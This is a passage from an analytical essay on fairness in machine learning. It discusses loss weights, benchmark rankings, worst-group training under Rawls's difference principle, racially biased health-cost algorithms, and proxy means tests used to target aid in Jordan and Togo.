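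Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for constraints wherever a requirement is non-negotiable. A weight fixes a trade-off, and the designer learns the resulting level only after training. In one of their examples, the designer wants a neural network with at least half of its connections removed, and has to train it seven times with different weights before the result is close enough. They also think weights make it easier to relax a requirement unnoticed. A company can pass off a lower weight on fairness as routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible change that others can contest. They concede that a model may meet a constraint on its training records but fail it on new cases.

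Other methods postpone the choice. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) distinguishes methods that need a preference before training from those that produce a set of trade-offs. It works on a third kind, which learns a mapping from any set of preferences to a suitable model. Such a method could give the agency P, Q, R and many models in between without a new training run for each, but the agency would still have to choose among them.

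The fact that a model minimises a single loss is a weak explanation for why machine-learning systems measure only one good. The agency could measure two goods by training one model to predict pay and another to predict control over hours, each with its own loss, and giving a caseworker both predictions.

### A limited supply needs a ranking

An agency faces pressure to combine the two predictions when it has too few places for everyone. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) describes a public agency that allocates a scarce resource by a rule of the form "give it to clients who have attribute *Y*". If the agency cannot yet observe *Y*, such as whether a jobseeker will still be unemployed in six months, it predicts *Y* and applies the rule to the prediction. With 300 applicants for 100 training places, it can sort them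 by score and give places to the first 100. Lundgard warns that if such systems used measures with several values, ambiguous rankings might stop them from working at all.

This is a stronger cause than the single loss, but it requires only an order of applicants, and an order can draw on many goods. In the United States, the system for allocating donated lungs ranks patients by a weighted sum of several attributes, according to Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*. The order doesn't have to be complete either. Suppose the employment agency tries every set of weights that its staff consider reasonable, and finds that 80 applicants are always in the top hundred and 190 never are. It then has 20 places left for the other 30 applicants, and could fill them by lottery or interview.

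Ranking people by one quantity does not avoid weights either. In *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, Hu and Chen (2018) write society's welfare as *W* = Σ *wᵢuᵢ*, where *uᵢ* is person *i*'s welfare and *wᵢ* is how much it counts. They then ask which weights would make a simple classifier's allocation of loans the best one. Suppose two applicants have the same score, and a loan would add 4 units to the poorer one's welfare and 2 to the richer one's. Someone maximising *W* would be indifferent between them only if the richer applicant's welfare counted twice as much. Among people with equal scores, each person's implied weight is inversely proportional to the welfare they would gain. The lender never chose these weights, but its ranking makes sense as a way of promoting welfare only if they are right.

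### What the records contain

Models learn only from recorded outcomes. Ordinary business produces financial records, because a bank has to log each repayment and an insurer each bill, but nobody records when a person stops believing that their plans are worth carrying out.

For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they choose what a model should predict. The interviewees mostly started from the data they had, whereas textbooks on measurement advise starting from a concept and then collecting data to fit it. They wanted the training label to be valid, meaning it captured the concept they cared about, but also to be simple, require few resources, and be easy to predict and usable elsewhere.

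Interviewees often gave up some validity to meet other criteria. One planned to use a heart condition as the measure of diabetes complications, but found it hard to predict and switched to kidney function, which was closely related to measurements already in the data. Another would go ahead with a project only if the model scored at least 0.7 on a common measure of predictive performance, where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Guerdan and colleagues found no such firm cutoffs for validity, and suggest this is because predictive performance is summarized in a single number, while judging validity requires several kinds of evidence.

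Labels that combined several outcomes were also harder to implement and defend. The head of a data science team considered an essay-scoring model with several targets but dropped it because the extra parts made the code unreliable. Someone else built a composite measure of student engagement, but engineers and product managers distrusted it whenever it showed that a new feature had not helped. A single outcome that they regarded as "hard data" was easier to defend. One interviewee had more success comparing students' grades with what their test scores would predict and treating the gap as a sign of work ethic. The results matched which students later stayed on and graduated.

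We cannot tell from fifteen interviews how common these compromises are. But missing data is a strong reason for them, since no choice of weights can bring in a good that was never recorded, though the reason is stronger for some goods than for others. Work permits, voting rights, positions of authority and many of the social bases of self-respect are matters of public record, so an office that leaves out Ben's tied permit and his lack of a vote cannot always claim that the information does not exist. Feelings, health and the hours someone spends caring for a parent are harder to record, and collecting such data has drawbacks. An interviewee who worked on a mathematics tutor thought it wrong to test pupils more often just to get better labels, because the tests would take time away from lessons.

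### Benchmarks and Arrow's theorem

Researchers compare models on *benchmarks*, standard collections of tasks with a score for each. A benchmark usually produces one ranking of the models. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) say in *Vote'n'Rank* that this ranking typically follows "unspoken utilitarian principles", because it orders models by their average score. A model that is excellent at nine tasks and useless at the tenth can therefore come first.

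Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores, and others combine only the rankings that the tasks produce. Arrow's theorem applies to benchmarks that combine rankings. One of its conditions is that the order of two models should not depend on whether a third is in the competition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks, in which a model N joins three others:

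| Tasks | Best to worst, before N | Best to worst, after N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | K, L, M | K, L, N, M |
| 5 to 7 | L, M, K | L, N, M, K |
| 8 and 9 | M, K, L | M, K, L, N |

The benchmark counts how often each model beats another on a task. Before N arrives, K and L have 10 wins each. Afterwards L has 19 and K has 16, so L moves ahead, although every task ranks K and L exactly as it did before. (The paper credits K with 17, but its rankings give 16.)

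Averaging scores avoids the theorem because it uses more information than rankings, but it requires a point on one task to be worth the same as a point on another. Zhang and Hardt note that if progress is easier on some tasks, an average rewards work on those tasks. The index problem for primary goods is similar, because an index has to weight different goods against each other.

They also tested eighteen existing benchmarks, seven that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the tasks disagreed about which models were best, the more the final ranking shifted after changes that should not matter, such as adding random labels to a task. A benchmark that repeats a single task many times would be perfectly stable. Anyone who wants a stable ranking therefore has a reason to choose tasks that agree, and tasks agree most when they measure the same thing.

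Arrow's theorem is not a reason to give up on several criteria, however. It shows that no method works for every possible combination of rankings, and real combinations are less varied than that. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, let criteria vote instead of tasks. On a test of formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three language models, Qwen1.5 the fastest and GPT-3.5 the briefest. By majority vote, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, so there was no winner. They then checked how often majority voting gives a consistent ranking, using 83 sets of models, 57 subjects and three criteria at a time:

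| Criteria | Consistent rankings |
|---|---|
| Three measures of accuracy | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.84% |

The measures of accuracy agree because they are nearly identical, differing in details such as how much extra text an answer may contain. When the criteria really differ, about a fifth of the rankings fail. For those cases, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting a shortlist, which is a partial ordering.

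Differences among users raise the same difficulty. LMArena is a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and it turns their votes into one estimate of quality per model. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that some users want concise answers and others want warm ones. It proposes methods from social choice theory that would give each large group of like-minded users some representation near the top of the ranking.

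These rankings all compare models, so they affect the measurement of people only indirectly. A housing office doesn't need to follow leaderboards, but its software comes from a field where the easiest way to show progress is a higher score on a shared test, and no such test measures whether the office found the right person.

### Whose goal the model serves

A lender predicts repayment because it wants its money back, not as a rough proxy for how well off its applicants are. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2023) makes the general point that decision systems usually serve the decision maker's goal and also produce benefits and harms for the people they sort. Hu and Chen find the same priority given to the decision maker's goals in fairness research, which tends to measure the downside of a fairer system as lost accuracy or lost gains to the vendor.

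This is probably the strongest cause for private firms, because it would remain if all the others disappeared. Even if a bank had complete records of its applicants' rights, health and self-respect, and an agreed way to weigh them, it would have no commercial reason to lend to whoever had least. The cause is much weaker for an agency that exists to help people in need, and a narrow label there is more likely to be a mistake by the agency's own standards.

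Research on fairness could compensate by asking what a decision is worth to the people it affects, but much of it assumes an answer. Kuppler and colleagues explicitly set aside differences in conversion and take a given amount of a resource to be equally valuable to everyone. Holding the measure fixed is reasonable for their purpose, which is to compare rules such as equality, sufficiency and desert. On this assumption, though, a place on a training course is worth as much to Dana as to Eli, even if the classroom is up a flight of stairs.

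*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* turns the assumption into an explicit choice. Let *d* be 1 if someone gets a loan and 0 if not, and let *y* be 1 if they would repay it and 0 if not. The benefit to that person is

*u* = *w*₁₁*dy* + *w*₁₀*d*(1 − *y*) + *w*₀₁(1 − *d*)*y* + *w*₀₀(1 − *d*)(1 − *y*)

For any one person, three of the four terms are zero, so the formula just looks up the value of what happened to them. Suppose that a loan someone repays is worth 5 to them, a loan they default on costs them 8 through debt and a damaged credit record, and a refusal is worth 0. A bank lends to 60 out of 100 applicants in each of two groups:

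| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans repaid | 54 | 42 |
| Loans in default | 6 | 18 |
| Total benefit | 222 | 66 |
| Average benefit per applicant | 2.22 | 0.66 |

The bank satisfies statistical parity because it approves 60% of each group, but the first group gets more than three times as much benefit. Statistical parity looks fair here only if every loan is worth the same to the borrower, whether or not it ends in default.

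The framework also allows different values for different groups, an extension it connects with Sen's work on conversion. This is an improvement because critics can now dispute the 5 and the −8. It does not by itself broaden the measure, since *u* is still one number and whoever sets the values has to decide how a damaged credit record compares with a new van.

### Asking people for the weights

Zilberstein and colleagues tried to get such values from people directly. They wanted a policy for allocating donor hearts that takes account of six outcomes, and asked 26 members of academic communities to compare pairs of imaginary results. One result might have fewer deaths on the waiting list, for example, and the other more transplants for patients from poor areas. After about 40 answers per person, an algorithm could estimate the weights behind that person's choices. The averages were:

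| Outcome | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 |
| Share of patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are hard to match biologically | 0.10 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged areas | 0.09 |
| Distance each heart travels | 0.04 |

Each person's weights correctly predicted about 76% of their answers to ten further questions. Zilberstein and colleagues then trained a policy to maximise the weighted sum and tested it in a simulation based on patient records from 2019. By this standard, the policy achieved 95% of what an allocator with perfect foresight could have, while the existing American policy achieved 66%.

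This is good evidence that a system can pursue several outcomes at once, so neither the single loss nor the need for a ranking forces a designer to measure only one thing. The system still needs weights, however, and the participants disagreed a good deal about them. The weight for survival on the waiting list averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Taking the mean gives the system one set of weights but doesn't resolve the disagreement. A weighted sum also allows a large enough gain in one outcome to make up for a loss in another, which Rawls's lexical priority forbids. Zilberstein and colleagues chose a weighted sum partly because they proved that, with no restriction on people's preferences, finding the best outcome can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

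The combined score can obscure differences that are easy to see in the separate figures. In the same simulation, a narrow policy gave each heart to the patient with the most predicted years of life to gain, ignored everything else, and still reached 92% on the combined score, barely below the broad policy. But the broad policy gave transplants to 66.2% of patients from disadvantaged areas, compared with 60.8% under the narrow one.

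The method also lets participants weigh only the outcomes on its list. A transplant system can calculate all six from its records, and none describes how well patients live after the operation. A participant who cared most about whether patients could go back to work could not give that outcome any weight.

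## The difference principle applied to predictive accuracy

A model trained to minimise its average loss can do well overall and still do badly for a small group, because a small group contributes little to the average. Some researchers instead train the model to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, and they present this as a version of Rawls's difference principle.

### Minimising the highest loss

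Write θ for the adjustable numbers in a model and *R*ₖ(θ) for the model's average loss on group *k*. *Worst-group training* looks for

min over θ of max over *k* of *R*ₖ(θ)

For each possible model, we find the group with the highest loss. We then choose the model for which that loss is lowest. Lower loss is better, so this corresponds to making the smallest share as large as possible.

Suppose 90% of a speech recogniser's users have accent A and 10% have accent B, and that the loss is the share of words it gets wrong:

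| Model | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| G | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.168 |
| H | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Ordinary training selects F, which has the lowest average loss. Worst-group training selects G, because its highest group loss is only 0.24. A strict equality rule would select H, although H has a higher loss than G for both groups.

If developers know which group each user belongs to, they can get from F to G by changing the groups' weights. Group B's natural weight is 10%, and G becomes the better choice once that weight passes about 19%, so a program that keeps raising the weight of the group with the higher loss will eventually reach G. Engineers worked on similar rules for data networks long before researchers applied them to fairness in machine learning. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) cites a 1991 paper on max-min fairness in these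 networks.

The name "MinMax fairness" is also used for a standard closer to equality. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (Buijsman, 2023) quotes a 2022 definition under which a model is fair if it makes no more systematic errors for any subgroup than for the others. H meets this definition and G does not. Buijsman objects that the difference principle concerns how well the worst-off do in absolute terms, not how far they are behind others.

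### Training without group labels

Many services don't know which demographic groups their users belong to. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) presents an early method for this situation and describes it as a direct instance of Rawls's theory, with predictive accuracy as the resource to allocate.

They also worried that people who get poor results from a service tend to leave, so the next model has less data about people like them. Suppose 1,000 new users with each accent join every month, and the share of each group's existing users who leave that month equals the group's error rate. With model F, the number of A users settles at 10,000, because the 10% who leave each month equal the 1,000 who join. The number of B users settles at 2,000. Group B then supplies only a sixth of the data for the next model, even though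 equal numbers join from each group.

In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups began with the same number of users and similar accuracy. Small chance differences grew with each round of ordinary training, and after 500 rounds the data contained almost nobody from one group. Their method kept accuracy for the smaller group at about 80%.

The method is a form of *distributionally robust optimisation*. It trains a model to do well on the actual mix of users and on other mixes that weight the users differently. If these include a mix made up entirely of group B, B's loss can be no higher than the loss on the worst mix, so reducing the worst-mix loss lowers the limit on B's loss. The developer has to specify how small the smallest group might be, but not who belongs to each group.

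The training program leaves out every example whose loss is below a threshold and squares the excess for the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.4 adds nothing to the total, one with a loss of 0.7 adds 0.04, and one with a loss of 1.5 adds 1. The third example counts 25 times as much as the second, so the model improves mainly where it is doing worst.

But a high loss does not prove that someone belongs to a neglected group. The examples with the highest losses could be spam, or unusual cases from a group that the model serves well on average. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They call their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the minorities it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

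### The autocomplete test

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on software that suggests the next word as someone types. They used 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted into African-American English and Standard American English by estimating the writers' demographic group. They trained ten simple models, five by the ordinary method and five by their own, with the share of African-American English ranging from 10% to 90%.

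Hashimoto and colleagues then recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects with help from one of the models, rated the experience from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used the answers to simulate how many users would stay over time, since a live trial would have cost too much.

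When African-American English was the minority dialect, the new method raised the median satisfaction of people typing it from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell only slightly for people typing Standard American English.

Lundgard points out that the researchers collected no demographic information about the participants. Someone who retyped tweets in African-American English may never have spoken it. The test is therefore reasonable evidence that the method makes such text easier to copy, but not that speakers of the dialect want the suggestions.

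Lundgard thinks speakers of African-American English might or might not welcome more accurate text predictions in their dialect. Messaging apps often mark its words as misspelled, so better predictions could be a relief. But speakers sometimes use a dialect to express solidarity and resist the dominant language, and they might find it insulting or presumptuous for a phone company to finish their sentences in it. A researcher could find out only by asking them.

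Even among participants, accuracy was an imperfect measure of satisfaction. Their comments suggested that they cared more about the system completing slang than common words, although the training loss did not distinguish between the two. Hashimoto and colleagues describe this as a slight mismatch between the loss and what people wanted.

### Applying the rule to people's ratings

By 2025, researchers were also applying distributive principles to *federated learning*, in which several organisations or devices train a shared model without pooling their data. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) sets out the difference principle alongside utilitarianism. It explains the principle in terms of "material distribution", but a shared model provides a hospital with predictions. The hospital with the most unusual patients may get the least accurate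 predictions, which would put it in the same position as the users with accent B.

Researchers have also used worst-group training on human ratings of language models. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer and then train the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. If the raters disagree, training on the average favours the majority. Suppose 80 raters like brief answers and 20 like detailed ones, and they give these marks out of ten:

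| Style | The 80 raters | The 20 raters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 9 | 3 | 7.8 |
| Medium | 7 | 6 | 6.8 |
| Detailed | 3 | 9 | 4.2 |

Training on the average produces brief answers. Worst-group training produces medium-length answers, because the less satisfied group then gives a rating of 6. This seems a sensible compromise on style, and ratings are closer than accuracy to what users care about.

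Ratings measure satisfaction, so Rawls's objection about people who detest a minority religion also applies to them. If such raters give a 1 to any answer that describes the religion politely, they become the least satisfied group, and worst-group training changes the answers to please them. Worst-group training also assumes that a 6 from one group means the same as a 6 from another. A group that marks everything harshly would get priority even if it was quite happy with the answers.

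### The highest loss and the worst-off people

Accuracy is not on Rawls's list of primary goods, and ranking groups by it can change who counts as worst off. Suppose a lender's model is wrong about 20% of self-employed consultants, who earn $150,000 on average, and 8% of cleaners, who earn $22,000. The consultants' incomes vary more from year to year, so their repayments are harder to predict. Worst-group training would improve predictions for the consultants and might worsen them for the cleaners. Buijsman likewise objects that MinMax fairness does not single out the people who are worst off in society as a whole.

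More accurate predictions about a group's members do not always benefit the group. Lundgard gives the example of face recognition, which has often been less accurate for minorities. A more accurate system would reduce the risk that police arrest the wrong person, but it would also help them track members of a group that they already watch too closely. Whether the group gains overall depends on how the police use the system, which its error rate does not measure.

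Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that we have to study the organisations that use them. This claim seems too strong for a speech recogniser, because someone who dictates messages all day plainly benefits when it gets more words right. It is much more plausible for a score that a judge or a caseworker may follow, ignore or misunderstand.

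Hashimoto and colleagues also borrow an argument about stability from Rawls, who thought that the worst-off would willingly support a society governed by the difference principle. In their model, support means staying with the service. That is a reasonable test for an autocomplete app, which people can delete. But people whom a benefits office treats badly may have nowhere else to go, so their continued presence in the data would not show that they accepted the system.

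### The principles that come first

Lundgard notes that researchers who apply only the difference principle skip the two requirements Rawls ranks above it, equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

A system can have very low error rates and still violate people's rights. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) makes this point about automated decisions in general. Suppose a government scans private messages to predict who will join a protest, and its model is equally accurate for every ethnic group. Worst-group training has no accuracy gap to correct, but the government is still punishing people for exercising a basic liberty, and a more accurate model would make this worse.

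In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) consider the liberty principle less applicable to commonly discussed algorithms, such as those for hiring or insurance premiums. They have a point about insurance, since a higher premium does not normally take away anyone's basic rights. But courts use COMPAS to help decide whether to detain people, and freedom from arbitrary arrest is one of Rawls's basic liberties, so in that case the liberty principle comes first.

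To protect fair opportunity in decisions about jobs and education, Buijsman recommends comparing selection rates across groups, if necessary among people who are alike in relevant respects. He reasons that talent is equally distributed between groups, so equal opportunities would lead to equal selection rates. He accepts some loss of accuracy to make the rates equal.

Equal selection rates are only part of fair opportunity, as Buijsman says. A university could admit equal shares of rich and poor applicants even though most poor children had left school before they could apply. To help those children, the government would have to improve their schools, which the university cannot do by adjusting its admissions model. As Buijsman and Veluwenkamp observe, an employer could equalise selection rates by choosing staff by lottery, which would seem unfair to the best-qualified applicants.

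### One decision and many decisions

Even if a lender had no reason to worry about rights or opportunities, it would still be using the difference principle for something Rawls did not design it for, because the principle governs the basic structure of society. *Transparency as design publicity* explains that Rawls wants economic institutions as a whole, including taxation, to give the worst-off groups the best prospects.

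An article from the ethics centre the Prindle Institute (2026) on whether algorithmic fairness is impossible starts from this restriction. One could reply that if the difference principle is good for a whole society, it should also be good for each part. A society in which every decision favoured the worst-off would then favour them overall.

Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, argues that this does not follow. Decisions can satisfy the principle one by one without satisfying it together. Suppose two people face two rounds of decisions, and that each pair of numbers gives the first person's benefit and then the second's:

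| | Equal option | Unequal option |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | (2, 2) | (1, 10) |
| Round 2 | (2, 2) | (10, 1) |
| Total | (4, 4) | (11, 11) |

In each round, the lowest share is 2 under the equal option and 1 under the unequal one. *Maximin*, the rule that the lowest share should be as high as possible, therefore selects the equal option twice, and both people end up with 4. The unequal options would have given both people 11. Applying the rule to each round leaves the worst-off person 7 units poorer and makes the final result no more equal.

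The example depends on the two people taking turns to lose. If the second round had also offered (1, 10), the unequal options would have given the first person only 2 in total, and choosing the equal option twice would have been right. *Fairness and Aggregation* (Paseau and Saunders, 2015) describes a more general version of the problem, in which two unfair distributions can cancel out and two distributions that are each fair in isolation can be unfair together.

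Whether maximin works when applied to each decision separately depends on how strongly a person's disadvantages in different decisions are correlated. Suppose everyone faces twenty decisions, and each can either give everyone 2 or give 1 to half the people and 10 to the rest. The equal option gives everyone a total of 40. If a separate coin toss determines who gets 10 each time, the unequal option gives people 110 on average, and only about one person in 5,000 ends up with less than 40. But if the same credit score determines all twenty decisions, half the people get 1 every time and end up with 20.

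Real decisions probably fall somewhere in between. A poor credit record can make it harder to get a loan, rent a flat or find a job, so the same people may keep losing. Franke's argument proves that maximin isn't guaranteed to work case by case, but not that it usually fails. The totals also treat a unit of benefit as worth the same in every round. If the first round is about a loan and the second about a job interview, we need an index before we can add up their benefits.

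A reply, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), suggests that society-wide measures such as a universal basic income or taxes on billionaires may do more to reduce inequality. This is close to Rawls's approach, because taxes and transfers can be based on the combined result of many decisions, which a single lender cannot see.

Buijsman thinks the principles should apply on a smaller scale too. Companies are part of society and their decisions affect its structure, so he doubts that a society could satisfy Rawls's principles if only its governments followed them. This is a good reason for a bank to care whether its loans harm poor people, but a weaker reason for it to maximise the position of the worst-off in every decision because, as Franke argues, the worst-off might lose if every company did so.

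### Systems that cover a whole country

The case for applying the difference principle is stronger when a system sets taxes or benefits for a whole country. People cannot opt out of such a system, and it affects the life prospects of entire social classes. It resembles a tax code, which Rawls includes in his theory, more than a bank's decision about one loan.

Philosophers disagree about which institutions belong to the basic structure. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some include only those with legal power to coerce, which rules out private companies, while others go by how profound an institution's effects are. A state benefits system qualifies on both views, but a private credit score that every bank and landlord uses would qualify only on the second.

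Even a national benefits system is only one part of the basic structure. Suppose it gives the poorest households an extra $1,000 a year, but the housing agency counts the payment as income and cuts their rent support by $1,200. The change looks good for the worst-off if we examine only the benefits system, but it leaves the poorest households $200 a year worse off. Legislators applying the difference principle would have to look at both agencies together.

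They would also have to ask what primary goods the households could expect, not how accurately the system predicted their incomes. An error that leaves a family without money for food matters a great deal, but because of the lost money rather than the inaccuracy itself. The reply about national systems therefore supports using Rawls's principle to judge some algorithms, but not using accuracy as the measure.

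### Buijsman's financial measure

To choose between fairness metrics, Buijsman would first ask which kind of error most affects people's welfare, and then choose the model that leaves the worst-off with the highest absolute level of welfare. He thinks the worst error in lending is a false positive, a loan to someone who cannot repay it. In medical diagnosis, the worst error will often be a false negative, because a missed disease delays treatment.

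A study of mortgage applications illustrates the problem. Buijsman reports that its researchers, Zou and Khern-am-nuai, trained a model to treat black applicants more equally, with these results:

| | Original model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | 17.4% | 1.46% |
| Black applicants approved | 4,722 | 12,494 |
| Average loan to them | $258,280 | $163,820 |

Total lending to black applicants rose by about $827 million. (Buijsman gives $1,273 million, which leaves out the fall in the average size of the loans that the original model would also have made.) But the share of all applicants unable to repay who were approved anyway, the false positive rate, rose by 362%. Buijsman thinks it plausible that black applicants ended up worse off overall, though the study did not report how many of them received loans they could not afford.

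In a hypothetical example, 100 people from a marginalised group apply for loans. One model approves 40, of whom 38 repay and 2 default. Another approves 60, of whom 48 repay and 12 default. The second model adds ten successful loans and ten defaults. If a successful loan leaves a borrower $5,000 better off, the second model is better for the group only if a default costs the borrower less than $5,000. Approval rates and error rates don't measure that cost.

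Buijsman and Veluwenkamp accept that equal false positive rates are only a stand-in for this result. If the rates fail to track it, the bank can find a fairer model by "maximizing the financial position of the marginalized group". They propose this measure only for the bank case and warn that one metric will rarely capture all of a concept such as fairness. They also concede that the measure would be harder to include in training than the usual metrics.

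This is a clear improvement on accuracy, because it counts what happens to people after the decision. It would also prevent a bank from equalising error rates by making everyone worse off. Its main practical weakness, which Buijsman identifies, is that we often cannot predict how a decision will affect people's welfare in the long run. He replies that a best estimate of the right quantity is still useful, which seems fair.

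However, a group's financial position is a simple resource measure. Buijsman usually writes of "welfare", but he finds no measure of it that suits every case, so he proposes starting with the good that the algorithm distributes, which for a bank is money. Rawls uses money to identify the least advantaged only when other conditions hold, such as equal liberties, and a bank cannot tell from its records whether they do. Suppose one lender leaves its borrowers $500 better off than a rival would, but requires them to install an app that reads their messages and tracks where they go. The first lender is better for the group when judged by financial position, because that measure does not count the borrowers' loss of privacy.

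The marginalised group may also differ from the least advantaged. Buijsman recognises that black mortgage applicants are not exactly the worst-off, and he recommends also looking at people of low socio-economic status. But many of the poorest people never apply for a mortgage because they have no savings for a deposit. A bank could do as much as possible for every group of applicants without affecting these people, and its data would not record their position.

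## Spending, consumption and assets as measures of need

A bank doesn't set out to find the poorest people, but many health and welfare programmes do try to find the people in most need. They often rank people by a single quantity, such as medical costs, household spending or the value of what a family owns. Suppose an aid agency wants to help the worst-off families, takes these to be the families that eat least, and looks for them by predicting what each family spends. Its ranking can go wrong in three ways:

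| Fault | Example | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | A family spends $2 a day per person, but the model predicts $4 | Better data or a better model |
| Bad proxy | A family does spend $4, but half goes on medicine and they are hungry | A different training label |
| Narrow measure | A family eats enough, but the law bars the parents from working | Counting other goods as well |

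We can tell these faults apart by imagining that the agency had perfect information. If it knew exactly what every family spent, the prediction errors would disappear. If it also knew how much every family ate, so would the mistakes caused by the bad proxy. Any remaining mistakes would mean that the measure was too narrow.

Comparing error rates reveals only prediction errors, as the housing office example showed. Error fairness, proposed by Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2022) in *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, has the same limit. It requires that a model's errors not differ systematically from person to person.

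### Medical costs in place of illness

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm at an academic medical centre. The care programme automatically selected patients with scores at or above the 97th percentile, and relied on doctors' advice for those between the 55th and 96th. The researchers also had medical records, so they could check whether black and white patients with the same score were equally ill.

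At the 97th percentile of risk score, black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses on average than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that removing the disparity would raise black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was the training label, which was the cost of a patient's care. The health system spends less on black patients than on equally ill white patients because black patients have less access to care. Suppose two women both have diabetes, asthma and heart disease. One sees several specialists, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other can't take time off work for appointments, and her care costs $7,000. Because cost is a bad proxy for illness, even a model that predicted both figures to the dollar would rank the second woman as less in need.

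According to Chicago Booth, the manufacturer confirmed the bias on national data covering more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. But even a perfect count of illnesses could be too narrow, because two patients with the same three conditions would count as equally in need even if one of them lived alone and couldn't read the instructions on her medicine.

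*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that the original finding concerns one algorithm at one medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. The manufacturer's own check makes it unlikely that the bias was peculiar to that centre, but it is not evidence about other companies' products, and there are many of those to check. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023), an organisation that pays for health care reports using algorithms in almost every part of its business.

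Researchers have published checklists for spotting bias, but *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) found no agreed quantitative method for routinely testing models already in use. In 2024, the US health department issued a rule under the Affordable Care Act that forbids federally funded hospitals and insurers to discriminate through such tools and requires them to look for tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input. The cost algorithm did not use race, so a search of its inputs would have missed the problem, which came from what it predicted.

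### From a survey to a cut-off

A *means test* limits help to people whose income or wealth is below some level. As *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* (2022) explains, central governments often lack recent and reliable data on how each family lives. Many therefore use a *proxy means test*, which predicts a family's income or spending from facts that are easier to check. Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, describe the test behind Jordan's main cash programme:

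1. In 2017 and 2018, a government survey recorded the income and spending of a sample of households, along with facts about their members, homes and possessions.
2. Analysts used the survey to fit a formula that predicts spending from these facts and gives each fact a weight.
3. When a household applies for aid, the formula predicts its income from the same facts.
4. The aid agency takes either the predicted income or the income that the household reports, whichever is higher, and divides it by the size of the household.
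5. Households below a cut-off of 119.2 dinars per person a month qualify, unless one of eleven filters excludes them. For example, a household with a maid or a car less than five years old gets nothing.

The government chose the cut-off according to what the programme could afford, so a household just above it may still be poor.

A single possession can decide whether a family qualifies. The size of the weights suggests that the formula predicts the logarithm of spending, so adding a weight multiplies the predicted spending. Owning one car adds 0.4368 + 0.27. If the car is twenty years old, its age changes this by −0.0307 × 20 + 0.0004 × 20². The total is about 0.25, which raises the prediction by nearly 30%. A family with a predicted 100 dinars per person without the car would have about 129 with it and would no longer qualify.

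The formula uses disability only to predict spending. If half of a household's working-age members are disabled, its predicted spending falls by about 10%, because such households tend to spend less. The formula makes no allowance for what they need to spend. Spending is a bad proxy for living standards when people differ in conversion. Dana, the office worker who uses a wheelchair, pays $7,400 in disability costs, and a measure of total spending would count that money as part of her standard of living.

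### Phone records in Togo

In April 2020, Togo began paying people who had lost work during the pandemic. It had no register of poor households, so it first paid informal workers around the capital, whom it identified from the voter roll. It next wanted to reach the rural poor. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped design and test the method for doing this, which they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

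Researchers used wealth estimates from satellite images to identify the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. They then surveyed mobile phone users, matched each person's answers to their phone-use records, and trained a model to predict poverty from those records. The programme could afford to pay 29% of the people in the chosen cantons.

Aiken and colleagues compared methods by their *exclusion error*, the share of the poorest 29% that a method misses. They did this for the actual rural programme and for an imaginary national one:

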